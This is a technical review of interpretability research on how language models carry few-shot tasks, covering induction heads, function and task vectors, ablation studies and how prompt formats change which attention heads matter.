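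The two remaining explanations are that some of the heads Crosbie and Shutova removed were also function-vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt suggest, or that induction matters more for abstract patterns than for capitals or antonyms. Crosbie and Shutova also blocked specific induction patterns in the attention without removing whole heads, which gives more direct evidence for induction. But this doesn't fully separate the two functions, because the heads behind GPT-J's function vectors also attend to the outputs of the examples. Repeating the removals on the same pattern tasks with the exclusion rule would be a better test.

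### Heads that change their function during training

The training history of the Pythia models may explain why the two scores are related. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of the seven models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction.

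One interpretation is that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn a more useful one. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared and kept improving throughout training, which would be consistent with induction contributing to accuracy at first. However, some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so they must have developed differently.

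Alternatively, a head may keep its induction function and acquire others, which would lower its induction score because its attention would serve several purposes. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does substantial harm. That result shows these heads are important, but it doesn't rule out mixed functions in the heads that did change. Removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop would test the first interpretation more directly.

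### What the shape of a removal curve can show

A curve of accuracy against the number of heads removed can indicate how concentrated a task is. The table gives three invented cases for a model with 1,000 heads. The model's accuracy is 60% with all its heads and 10% when it can no longer identify the task. The researcher removes the most important heads first.

| Heads removed | A few heads carry the task | 200 heads share it equally | Other heads can take over |
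|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 57.5% | 60% |
| 2% | 10% | 55% | 60% |
| 5% | 10% | 47.5% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 35% | 30% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If performance falls steeply at first and then levels off, this suggests that the task depends on a few heads, whereas a steady decline suggests that it depends on many. If performance stays flat and then drops, the model may have had spare heads that could replace the first ones removed.

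Accuracy can hide these differences because it counts each answer as either right or wrong. Suppose every prompt starts with a margin of 2 nats, and removing each head lowers it by 0.02 nats. The heads share the task equally and none compensates for another, yet accuracy stays the same until the hundredth removal and then collapses. This looks like the third case, although the cause is different. Plotting the margin would show the steady decline.

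Averaging over tasks can have the opposite effect. If each of 19 tasks fails abruptly but at a different point, their average declines gradually, so a gradual average curve doesn't prove that any single task is spread across many heads. The order of removal also matters. Bansal and colleagues removed the least important heads first, so the long flat part of their curve shows how many heads can be removed with little loss. The curves from Yin and Steinhardt instead show how quickly performance falls when the highest-scoring heads are removed.

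Comparing two curves can be more informative than looking at the shape of one. In Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment, the induction curve approached the function-vector curve as they removed more heads. Their results with the exclusion rule showed that this was probably because the two lists shared more heads as they grew longer. It is less likely that both groups support the task equally once enough heads are gone.

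### Induction that the model doesn't need

A model may contain many induction heads without depending on them. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this by trying to produce more induction heads during training. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters from scratch, in four versions each. One version read only natural text. The other three also read snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens, which were repeated in the same order in one version, in reverse order in another, and in either order at random in the third. The snippets were gradually phased out by the end of training. All versions of a given size used the same compute.

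After training, Sabry and Belz set the outputs of the strongest induction heads to zero. They describe these as the top 2% in each layer, which means one head per layer in models whose layers have 12 to 24 heads. They removed 12 of 144 heads from the smallest model and 30 of 720 from the largest. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks from Todd and colleagues. The figure in brackets is the change after removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

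| Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
| With repeated snippets | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
| With reversed snippets | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| With both kinds | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

The models trained only on natural text lost the most performance at every size. In the two smaller sizes, they also had slightly fewer visible induction heads. At 0.13 billion parameters, the natural-text model had three such heads, while the model trained with both kinds of snippet had five. Sabry and Belz conclude that a model can show more induction while depending on it less. They suggest that the snippets created several heads that could replace one another, so losing the strongest ones did less harm.

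The evidence is mixed on whether models with more visible induction heads depend on them more. At one billion parameters, the natural-text model had 12 visible induction heads, compared with six in the model trained with repeated snippets, and it also lost more accuracy. At 0.5 billion parameters, the order changes if we subtract the effect of removing random heads, which leaves an extra loss of 10.4 percentage points for natural text and 14.1 for repeated snippets.

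Results for the smallest models are hard to interpret. Removing random heads from the natural-text version raised its accuracy by 17%, which suggests a lot of noise. Shuffling the labels in the examples also didn't hurt performance at this size, so these models probably weren't learning the relation between inputs and outputs from the prompt.

We can't infer from a head's high induction score how much accuracy the model would lose without that head. The highest induction scores were close to 1 in the 0.5-billion-parameter models and below 0.5 in the one-billion-parameter models. Yet removing induction heads caused a greater relative loss in the larger natural-text model (19.5%) than in the smaller one (14.6%).

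### Damage and compensation

A model that has lost many heads may be in a state that never occurred in training, so the drop in performance can exaggerate the heads' importance. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this risk by replacing each removed head's output with its average. They also tried replacing it with zeros or with the output of another, randomly chosen head, and their main findings stayed the same. Comparing the results with those from removing random heads also helps, but it is an imperfect control because a random head may write a much smaller vector than the head under study.

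This problem is less serious for the OPT-66B result. This kind of damage should have made heads look more important than they are, yet about 70% of them could still be removed with little loss in performance.

Compensation has the opposite effect and makes heads look less important. *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, a forum post, copied the residual stream from a prompt with context into one without it, and found that the task first transferred at layer 12. Removing all the heads in layers 10 and 11 barely changed the model's answer to the prompt with context, but the task then transferred only from layer 14, and heads in layer 13 became much more active. Removing layer 13 delayed the transfer again, to layer 16. This is an informal report, but it fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 small can still copy names after losing its three main name-copying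 heads.

Compensation could also affect the finding that large models hardly need their induction heads. The exclusion rule keeps the top function-vector heads in place, and many of these have fairly high induction scores, so they may take over when the other induction heads are removed. The result shows only that few-shot accuracy hardly depends on those other heads while the function-vector heads are intact. The other heads might still contribute in the complete model. To check, researchers would need to remove both groups together and compare the drop in accuracy with the sum of the drops from removing each group separately.

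Even a reliable measure of the loss doesn't explain what the missing heads did. A presentation of *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* makes this point about ablation, and divides few-shot performance into recognising the possible answers and learning which answer belongs to which input. On the capital prompt, accuracy would fall whether the model stopped answering with cities or answered with the wrong city.

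## Can one vector at one position carry the whole task?

Attention heads write to the residual stream at every token and in every layer, but Hendel and colleagues inserted a single state, at one token after one layer, to convey a task. On some tasks, this worked almost as well as including examples in the prompt, but on others it gave only a small part of their benefit. The weak results could mean that the model holds part of the task at other tokens or layers, or that the state contains the whole task but doesn't work in a different prompt.

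### Where a task vector works

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for representations of the task at other tokens. They used Google's open Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Their prompts give each example as a question and an answer, such as "Q: Germany" and then "A: Berlin" on the next line, and end with a new question and "A:". The "Q", "A", colons and line breaks are the same for every task, so any difference in the model's state at these tokens must come from the words before them.

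They first inserted task vectors as Hendel and colleagues had, using the state at the last colon, just before the answer. Middle layers generally worked best again. They then varied the number of examples used to create the vector from 0 to 32. On most tasks, more examples made the vector more effective, and its accuracy stayed a fairly constant fraction of the accuracy reached with the examples themselves in the prompt. The state at one colon can therefore combine evidence from many examples.

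Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure at the other four format tokens: "Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A". For each one, they searched again for the best layer and inserted the state at the matching token of the new prompt. On most tasks, accuracy was close to zero however many examples the original prompt contained. They think the few exceptions, such as choosing the first of five words, occurred because the answer sometimes starts with the same token as the query.

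The task was still easy to detect at these tokens. Li and colleagues trained a linear decoder, a simple classifier, to identify from the model's state at one token which of 14 tasks it was doing. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, but the decoder was almost always right at every format token once the prompt contained a full example. Part of this success may come from vocabulary, because a prompt about countries uses different words from a prompt about fruit, whatever the task. But the decoder also did well on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, such as reversing a list and choosing its first word.

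These results are compatible, because a decoder can detect a difference that no later part of the model uses. The paper's title reflects Li and colleagues' preferred interpretation, which is that the model remains sensitive to the task throughout the prompt but doesn't form a version of it that can produce an answer until just before one is needed.

Moving states between different tokens makes this contrast less sharp. Inserting the state from the colon after "Q" at the colon before the answer partly restored some tasks, so at least some of the earlier failure must have come from the insertion position. In Qwen3, vectors from the answer colon also had some effect at other format tokens. Decoders trained only on the other tokens identified the task at the answer colon perfectly for tasks with a single answer, and about 75–80% of the time for list operations, where chance was at most 6%. The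 task information that decoders can detect seems to overlap with the information the model can use.

### Counting, and answers with several parts

Two of the 14 simple tasks gave poor results even at the answer colon. In one, the model counts the colours among three words, so the answer to "snake, gold, indigo" is "two", and in the other it counts fruit. The models became much better at both tasks with more examples, but a task vector from a prompt with 32 examples recovered less than half of their accuracy at all three sizes of Gemma 3.

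Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track an intermediate result, and that the model may not compress this process into one state. Two details make similar explanations based only on counting less convincing.

Saying whether the colour in a list comes first, second or third is a similar task that also requires following the list, but the models did not fail in the same way on it. In Qwen3, the vector also failed on English–French translation and on choosing the first of five words, neither of which involves counting.

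Inserting a task vector may also erase information the model needs. By the middle layers, the colon after "snake, gold, indigo" may already hold a partial count, which the vector would overwrite. A function vector avoids this problem because it adds to the state instead of replacing it. Li and colleagues tried function vectors too, and counting remained hard to restore, but they could only check this in Qwen3 because they couldn't get function vectors to work in Gemma 3.

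They also tested prompts that combine several tasks. For example, given "upper, Greece, artists", the model should answer "lower, Athens, artistes", which requires an antonym, a capital and a French translation. The vector from the colon restored the first answer but not the later ones. The length of the answer can't be the only reason, because the vector supported the whole answer on some tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a list. The model's inability to do the tasks can't be the reason either, because this comparison included only prompts that it answered completely correctly when given eight examples.

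To find the later subtasks, they inserted states at the commas within the answer. The table shows accuracy on the part of the answer right after the comma, both when the inserted state came from the colon and when it came from the matching comma of a prompt with examples.

| Model | State from the colon | State from the matching comma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% |
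| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% |

The comma's state clearly holds some information about the next subtask that the colon's state lacks. But it restored less accuracy than a task vector does when the same subtask appears alone, and it had almost no effect on subtasks after the next one. Li and colleagues conclude that the model probably needs both the colon and the comma to fully represent a later subtask.

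Inserting both states into the same prompt would test this more directly. The results in the table would also fit a simpler process, in which the model forms a new instruction at each comma and the insertion recovers it imperfectly. The task would then be spread over the prompt only because the model performs its parts one after another, not because a single answer depends on information at several tokens.

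Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) had already argued in *One Task Vector is not Enough* that a single vector can fall short. Their dataset, QuiteAFew, contains 3,096 few-shot tasks with 30 input-output pairs each, while Hendel and colleagues had used 18 tasks and Li and colleagues used 30 tasks. A larger collection makes a conclusion less likely to depend on a few convenient tasks. Li and colleagues consider their comma results consistent with this earlier work, since both suggest that the model can delay forming a subtask until a later token.

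### What a single example can express

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tried to predict which tasks a single vector can't convey. They propose that an inserted task vector acts like one example in the prompt, blended from the original ones.

They derived this from a simplified transformer whose attention is linear. It learns to solve regression problems in which each input x and output y are vectors, and an unknown matrix W turns x into y. From n examples, one layer of this model effectively estimates the matrix as

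W′ ∝ y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

and applies W′ to the query. Each example adds its output to the prediction in proportion to how well its input matches the query.

In this model, the state at the last arrow is a weighted sum of the examples, with a combined input x̄ and a combined output ȳ. After someone inserts it into a prompt without examples, it is the only example available, so the estimate becomes

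W′ ∝ ȳx̄ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so its output is always a multiple of ȳ. The query can change only the output's length and sign.

A task that runs in both directions shows the problem. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model has to switch the case of each letter. Suppose lower case is the vector (1, 0) and upper case is (0, 1). The example "a → A" turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and "B → b" does the reverse. If the model keeps a separate term for each of these examples, the two terms sum to a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two cases.

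If the model blends the examples equally, the combined input and the combined output are both (1, 1). The matrix then contains only ones and gives (1, 1) for either query, so upper and lower case score equally. Unequal weights don't help. If the example that produces upper case counts three times as much, the output favours upper case three to one for both queries, which is still wrong for one of them.

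Dong and colleagues proved that, in general, a rank-one matrix can turn x into y and y back into x only if y equals x or −x. They then tested Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt. The table compares tasks that run in one direction with tasks that mix both directions.

| Task | Forward, vector | Reverse, vector | Mixed, examples | Mixed, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
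| Present tense to gerund | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| English to Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| English to French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |

Upper and lower case give the clearest evidence. The model was always right when the prompt included examples, but with the vector it produced the correct letter and got the case right only about half the time. French is a weaker test because the model struggled even when the prompt included examples.

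However, the theory can't apply literally to a real language model. A matrix whose output always lies along one line couldn't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", yet the vector did this with 91% accuracy. The model's own weights must supply the letter, as they supply Pretoria or Damascus when a function vector makes the model name a country's capital city. The theory may still explain why one vector can't make the model use upper case for some queries and lower case for others.

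Copying and antonyms were the exceptions, as the theory predicts. The vector reached 98% on copying letters, where y equals x, and 73% on antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as the case where y equals −x. A simpler explanation for both results is that the vector has to convey only one relation per task. "Give the opposite", for example, is the right instruction for both "happy" and "sad".

The evidence that the vector is a blend is stronger than the evidence that it works like one example. Dong and colleagues found that in a language model, just before the layer where inserting the vector worked best, the last arrow drew on the outputs of all the examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a 2026 conference paper, also finds that each example contributes a small task signal and that a function vector is roughly the sum of these signals, with clearer examples counting more. But when Dong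 and colleagues tested Llama-13B on tasks such as changing a verb's tense, the vector alone gave 85.2% accuracy and one real example gave 56.2%. If the vector does act as an example, it is much better than a typical real one, perhaps because it combines ten.

### Inserting the task in several places

If a task is spread over several layers, inserting each part where the model normally produces it might work better than adding everything at one layer. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They selected 20 heads per model, then either added a function vector at the best single layer or inserted each head's average output at that head.

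Returning the outputs to their own heads gave higher accuracy than adding their sum at a middle layer in all three models, by up to 15.6 percentage points. Both versions used the same heads and the same averages, so the difference must come from how the averages were inserted. Adding the sum at a middle layer may lower accuracy because some outputs arrive earlier than usual and others later, which changes the computations they pass through before the answer.

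This gain may not apply to few-shot prompts. Pham and colleagues took the head outputs from prompts with written instructions, such as "Find the antonym", instead of examples. Todd and colleagues had made a similar comparison with few-shot prompts in GPT-J and found about the same peak accuracy either way. Pham and colleagues also found that selecting heads with a gradient-based method improved accuracy by up to 19.4 points over Todd and colleagues' patching method.

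Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, used every head instead of a selected group. For each layer l, they built a separate vector

v(l) = sum of w(l,j) · ā(l,j,t) over all heads j in that layer

where ā(l,j,t) is the head's average output, as before, and w(l,j) is a weight that they learned by gradient descent. In GPT-J, each task required 448 weights, one per head. They trained these weights to produce the right answer on prompts with shuffled labels, while leaving the model itself unchanged.

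This method had the highest accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons, which covered 15 tasks, each with and without examples in the prompt. The next table shows the averages over the 15 tasks without examples, for which GPT-J alone scored about 3%. In-context vectors, the third method, are calculated from differences between the model's internal states, separately for each layer.

| Method | Where it acts | Average accuracy |
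|---|---|---|
| Function vector | One layer | 24.5% |
| Task vector | One layer | 26.3% |
| In-context vector | Every layer | 31.1% |
| Learned weights over heads | Every layer | 41.2% |

The two methods that act at every layer did best, which fits the idea that the task is spread over layers. But the methods also differ in other ways, and the best one had the advantage of training on the right answers to each task. Some of its gains were very large, such as 36.3% compared with 4.3% for the function vector on matching people to their occupations.

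Saglam and colleagues intended the learned weights to approximate how the model itself combines its heads. But the training only rewards right answers, which many different combinations might produce. The researchers found no meaningful pattern in the weights, so these results don't show which heads, or how many, the model normally relies on.

Both of these studies spread the insertion over layers, whereas Dong and colleagues spread it over tokens, replacing the state at each arrow in a few-shot prompt with a different task vector. On tasks that mix two directions, Llama-13B scored 67.2% with four ordinary examples, 70.4% when they replaced only the last arrow, and 72.5% when they replaced them all. The average over all types of task rose by about one point, from 84.7% to 85.6%. On translation with one to three examples, replacing every arrow was slightly worse than replacing the last. Inserting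 vectors at more positions can help, but these gains are small, and the model could also have inferred the task from the real examples in the prompts.

### What a failed insertion can show

A model may represent a task well even if an inserted vector fails to reproduce it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on how well insertion works at a single token and layer. In the Gemma 3 models, for example, function vectors didn't restore performance, although task vectors from the same models worked on most of the simple tasks. The researchers suspect that the added vector was too weak relative to the residual stream, which grows larger in later layers.

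Strict scoring can also make an insertion look worse than it is. Pham and colleagues examined 41 wrong answers on the antonym task and found that 17 were synonyms of the expected word, such as "bad" for "evil". Another nine were fragments such as "un" that could have become valid antonyms if the model had continued. Counting all of these as correct raised accuracy to 96%. Li and colleagues also required exact matches, but they scored the few-shot answers the same way, which makes their comparison fairer.

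Some tests require the vector to do more than convey the task. Saglam and colleagues took small models that other researchers had trained to infer a mathematical function from example inputs and outputs, then gave them prompts longer than any in their training. The models did badly because they had never learned to handle the later positions. Function vectors helped only a little on linear functions, while the learned weights brought the error close to its level on prompts of normal length. A vector could contain the right function and still fail this test if it did not correct for the unfamiliar positions.

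Yang and colleagues trained vectors that succeed where simpler ones failed and that work at arbitrary layers and positions. The low accuracy of a vector taken from the model therefore doesn't show that every vector would do as badly. But a trained vector's success shows only that some vector can make the model perform the task. The model may never produce that vector when it reads examples.

Switching between upper and lower case is a task that could help separate these possibilities. If Dong and colleagues' theory holds for language models, even a trained vector at a single arrow should fail, because a single example gives a rank-one matrix. If a trained vector succeeds, the 55% accuracy in their experiment reflects how they obtained the vector, and a single position can express more than the theory allows.

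For answers with several parts, ablation would give better evidence about what the model normally uses. Researchers could keep the examples in the prompt and replace only the state at a comma with one from a prompt with a different second subtask. If the model then performs that other subtask, it must rely on the state at the comma even when all the examples are still in the prompt.

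## Do the same heads carry a task when the prompt changes?

Most of the head lists described so far come from prompts that show a task as a series of input-output pairs. But a model can also name the capital of Egypt after a written instruction, or pick it from four options. If the model used the same mechanism each time, heads found with one kind of prompt should matter for the others too.

### From examples to written instructions

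Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared examples with instructions on about 50 simple tasks, nearly all from Todd and colleagues. Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model than the ones they studied, wrote instructions such as "Map country names to their capitals" after seeing examples of each task. For each smaller model and task, the researchers kept the five instructions that worked best.

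They then scored heads by their causal indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues had. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they replaced it with text that didn't describe the task: random tokens, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task.

In the best models, a function vector built from the 20 highest-scoring heads raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% when added to a bare query. With the instructions in the prompt, the four main models averaged 71% to 85%, so the vector restored a good part of the ability but not all of it.

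Most of these heads were different from the ones Davidson and colleagues found using prompts with examples. The table shows how many of the top 20 heads the two lists share, and each list's average score on both kinds of prompt, in percentage points of probability.

| Model | Shared heads | Example heads, on examples | Example heads, on instructions | Instruction heads, on examples | Instruction heads, on instructions |
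|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7 | 1.39 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 7 | 2.56 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 1.36 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4 | 1.47 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

An overlap of four or seven heads out of 20 is small but above chance, since two random lists from these models would share less than one head on average.

The heads found with examples lose about 90% of their score when tested on instructions, while the heads found with instructions keep at least half of theirs when tested on examples. Davidson and colleagues infer that following an instruction uses heads that play a minor part in learning from examples. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a shuffled few-shot prompt still shows what kind of answer to give, which may make the right answer easier to restore. Each set of heads also has an advantage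 on the prompts used to select it.

Judging by these scores, instructions also seem to spread the task over more heads, while examples rely more on a few strong ones. The top 20 heads scored two to five times higher on average for examples than for instructions. In the two smaller models, though, the median score among the top 100 was almost the same for both kinds of prompt.

Adding both vectors worked better than adding either alone, except in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. This would make sense if the two vectors carried different information, but adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the gain probably comes from a stronger intervention.

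Further training after pre-training makes instruction vectors more effective. In the OLMo 2 models, their accuracy rose after fine-tuning on example responses and again after training on preferences between responses. Yet the number of shared heads in the Llama models was the same before and after further training. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this training adds another way of inferring the task and leaves the heads used for examples largely unchanged. The base models must already have some of what this added method needs, though, because instruction vectors from the further-trained models also worked in three of the base models.

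### The same heads with different outputs

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson presented the same examples as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. The examples covered seven relations, including antonyms and plurals. They tested a small and a large version of both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

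They compared function vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the same relation, the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors were nearly orthogonal. Different relations in the same format had very similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. For example, the multiple-choice vector for antonyms was much closer to the multiple-choice vector for plurals than to the open-ended vector for antonyms. The difference between formats remained when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter.

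A simple model shows what this means for reusing a vector. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part c for the relation and a part f for the format:

v(open) = c + f(open)

v(choice) = c + f(choice)

If c and the two format parts are all at right angles to one another and the two vectors have equal length |v|, their cosine similarity is |c|²/|v|². With a similarity of 0.05, c would make up 5% of each vector's squared length, and the format part would be over four times as long as c. Adding the multiple-choice vector to an open-ended prompt would then supply all of c, but it would also add the much larger multiple-choice format part.

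Vectors taken from different prompt formats also had different effects on ambiguous prompts. Each of these prompts gave three examples of one relation, then two English–French translations, then a query. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B assigned 49% probability to the start of the French "salé" and only 2% to the antonym "sweet". The antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts instead raised "su" and "dou", probably the starts of "sucré" and "doux". The multiple-choice vector raised an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in the prompts it came from had started with one.

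But nearly orthogonal vectors can still have similar effects. In another test on the same model, the researchers took the average output of one head at a time from multiple-choice prompts and patched it into open-ended English prompts that no longer showed the relation. Patching the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. Cosine similarity weighs all directions equally, while later layers may respond strongly to a small component the vectors share. The strength of the intervention may also matter, since patching gives a head an output of normal size, whereas the test with "salty" added the outputs of five heads, multiplied by ten.

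Patching between formats also identified some of the same heads as patching within them. Three heads in Llama 3.1 70B ranked in the top ten for every format, but even these wrote nearly orthogonal vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The same heads can therefore matter across formats even when the vector built from them changes. A head's effect can also change sign between tasks. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports a group of heads that opposes the right answer on one rule task and supports it on antonyms.

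### Heads with a more stable output

Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads whose output depends on the relation but not the format. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair among 1,050 prompts. They then checked how well these similarities matched a table that marked which pairs shared a relation. A high-scoring head gives similar outputs for antonym prompts in any format, and different outputs for plural prompts. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector.

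These are largely different heads. The top five by this score and the top five by causal effect shared no heads in any of the four models. The separation is less clear further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 lists shared 28 heads, compared with about ten expected by chance.

On the "salty" prompt, the concept vectors from English, French and multiple-choice prompts raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, a far more consistent effect than that of the function vectors. The concept vectors also work across languages, since those from English prompts made the model favour the Spanish word when the prompt asked for Spanish antonyms.

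However, concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, and the heads they come from were never among the five with the largest effects in patching. The vectors seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests, but they can't introduce one. *Causality ≠ Invariance* suggests that concept heads may detect the relation while function-vector heads carry it out, or that concept heads may form a backup that normally does little. Retesting the concept heads after removing the function-vector heads would help to decide between these explanations, since a backup should then become more important.

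### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

Changing the prompt may also affect only part of a task. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue split few-shot performance into recognising the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review, and learning which label fits the text. They looked for separate heads responsible for each part.

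Each label has a direction in the residual stream that raises its logit. The directions of all the labels in a task span a small subspace. The recognition score of a head is the length of its output a after projection P onto that subspace:

recognition = |P a|

The learning score measures how much the output favours the correct label over the others, relative to that length:

learning = average of a · (u(correct) − u(wrong)) / |P a|

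Here u(correct) and u(wrong) are label directions, and the average is over all wrong labels. Suppose the two directions are at right angles and have length 1, and "positive" is correct. A head that writes 3 units along each has a recognition score of 4.2 but a learning score of 0, because it raises both labels equally. A head that writes 1 unit towards "positive" and −1 towards "negative" has a recognition score of 1.4 and a learning score of 1.4, the highest learning score possible in this case.

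Yang, Cho and Inoue removed the top 3% of heads by each score (about 30 heads in Llama 3 8B) and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30% while the share of valid labels fell by only about 10%, so the model still answered with a label but chose the wrong one more often.

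The first result is not very surprising, because the score selects heads that write towards the labels. The separation between the two effects is more informative, and it held up when the researchers changed the prompts. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, the model could still read the labels but had nothing to learn a mapping from. Removing the learning heads then did little further harm, while removing the recognition heads still did a lot.

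The opposite test kept the texts and replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1". Removing the recognition heads mattered much less in this test. The model may recognise arbitrary labels with other heads, or it may recognise them less well even before any heads are removed. Across the seven datasets, the recognition heads were still more consistent than the learning heads, which varied widely. A list of recognition heads is therefore more likely to carry over to a new dataset, though perhaps not to a new kind of label.

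This division could also explain part of the difference between examples and instructions. The recognition heads pay much more attention than other heads to the labels in the examples, and a written instruction contains no such labels. Some heads would therefore drop out of the list even if the rest of the mechanism stayed the same. The two studies scored heads in different ways and used different tasks, so comparing their lists can't show whether this explanation is right.

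### Copying common and rare words

Changing a prompt's format can change what the model has to compute. The preprint *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words are. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model has to predict the target word next.

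The study covered five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers searched for a circuit three times on each of five word sets, four drawn from different frequency ranges and one mixed, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, removes a connection between two components if doing so changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. The resulting circuits are therefore sets of connections, or edges, rather than lists of heads.

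The first two columns of results below show how similar two circuits were, measured as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in either circuit. The third column shows how much of a full circuit's accuracy remains with only the edges that appear in all five conditions. The last column shows how much the edges that appear in only one condition help on the other conditions, compared with how much they help on their own condition.

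| Model | Similarity, same frequency | Similarity, different frequency | Accuracy kept by edges in all five | Help on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% | 97% |

In the larger models, two circuits for rare words could differ almost as much as a circuit for rare words and one for common words. Only 1–2% of the edges that seemed specific to one frequency appeared in all three searches. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added these edges to the shared ones, accuracy improved for every frequency, so the edges help with copying but are not specialised for rare or common words.

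Counting only the edges found in all five conditions makes the circuits look more different than they are. Edges found in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. This is probably because the model has several routes for the same information and each search keeps a slightly different selection of them, so an edge can be missing from one circuit even though the computation is the same.

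The shared edges include the standard copying mechanism, made up of induction heads and the earlier heads they depend on. In Pythia 1.4B, the strict overlap included all 25 heads that attended to the answer as induction heads should. The edges that varied came disproportionately from heads that spread their attention widely or placed it on the start of the text.

The size of a circuit also depended on the search method. EAP-IG estimates the importance of every edge from gradients instead of removing edges one by one. Its circuits reached 2% to 24% accuracy with as many edges as the ACDC circuits, which reached 42% to 96%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to exceed half of the full model's accuracy. Its circuits then reached only 36% to 60%, and would probably need still more edges to match ACDC.

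Scoring whole components instead of edges can hide such differences. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection of the components in the strict overlap, the overlap's accuracy in Pythia 1.4B rose by 85 percentage points. Two circuits may therefore use the same heads but connect them differently, so matching heads are weaker evidence than matching edges.

### One mechanism or several?

When a search finds different heads or edges for two prompts, the model may have two mechanisms for the task, or the search may have selected different parts of one mechanism. Repeating the search on the same prompts shows how much of the difference is noise, and using the heads or edges found for one prompt in place of those found for the other shows whether they can perform the same function.

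Copying counts as a single mechanism on both tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could find two mechanisms where they existed. They trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six models that had learned separate routes, circuits for the same rule had a similarity of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had a similarity of only 0.21. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. On a second natural task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun, edges specific to one frequency helped almost as much on the other frequencies, as with copying.

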